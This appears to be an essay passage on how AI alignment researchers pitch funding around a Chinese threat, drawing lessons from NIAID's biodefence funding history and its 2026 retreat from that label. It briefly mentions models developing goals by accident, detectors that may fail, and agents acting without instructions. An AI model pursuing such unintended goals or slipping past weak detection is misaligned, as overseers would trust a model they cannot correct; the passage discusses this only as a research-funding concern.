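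It becomes misleading if she exaggerates the Chinese threat or plans to do something else with the money. If she spends $700,000 of a $1 million grant studying goals that arise by accident, the agency may get a poor detector and trust a model that it shouldn't. Exaggeration can do even more harm, because officials who believe her might also shorten safety tests to stay ahead of China, or bar foreign researchers from American models.

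Biodefence offers a possible example. In 2002 NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, promised a vaccine and two kinds of drug for each of about two dozen diseases within ten years. Many experts thought this was unrealistic, and six years later no company had commercially manufactured any of the products. An anonymous scientist told Scientific American that Fauci had said he accepted the goal, which the White House demanded, to keep the job from going to the Pentagon or Homeland Security. The account is second-hand and hard to check, but NIAID openly gave a similar reason for welcoming the money, saying that another agency might not have embraced academic microbiologists. If the story is true, Fauci's promise protected a lot of good research but also gave critics a way to attack that research later.

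Leicht is suspicious of safety advocates' choice of message, but his suspicion isn't evidence that they deceived anyone. He has some sympathy for people who say "security" when they mean that AI will be a very big deal. But he thinks the shorthand makes it harder to tell how involved the security agencies are.

A researcher who justifies their work by a single threat also depends on the funder continuing to fear it. The funder can cut or redirect money even while the programme continues. Roll Call (2011) reported that BioShield, the US government's fund for buying biodefence drugs and vaccines, had lost about $1.5 billion of its $5.6 billion by 2011 through cancellations and transfers to other health programmes.

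The larger change came in 2026, when Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya announced in *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* that NIAID would stop treating biodefence and pandemic preparedness as one of its three main areas. About a third of its $6.6 billion budget still went to biodefence and emerging diseases, according to Briefly's *Key US infectious-diseases centre to drop pandemic preparation*, an extract from a report in Nature. Managers told staff to remove the word "biodefense" from the institute's web pages (Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*). NIH director Jay Bhattacharya described the old priorities as Fauci's legacy. In 2025, the agency had fired or reassigned the division chief who oversaw research on infectious diseases and microbiology, along with others.

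Leicht argues that securitisation is irreversible because secrets, contracts and budget lines are hard to undo. That may be true of secrets, but new leaders at NIAID ordered staff to delete a label that had attracted money for more than twenty years. The physician Nahid Bhadelia objected that the dangers wouldn't go away just because the institute stopped caring about them (CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*). A tuberculosis researcher can probably describe the same project as work on a disease that Americans have today, which will be harder for someone who studies only smallpox.

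Alignment researchers could face a similar change if Chinese developers fell far behind or the two countries reached an agreement on AI. Teams that had talked only about China would have to explain why their research still mattered, while those that had always said their tools also worked on accidental failures could take their results to another funder.

It is safer to give both reasons in the application. A team that does this could lose the grant to a competitor that writes only about China, if the reviewer prefers that. But the risk is smaller than it was in 2025, because applicants can now cite NSA guidance on agents that act without anyone's instructions.
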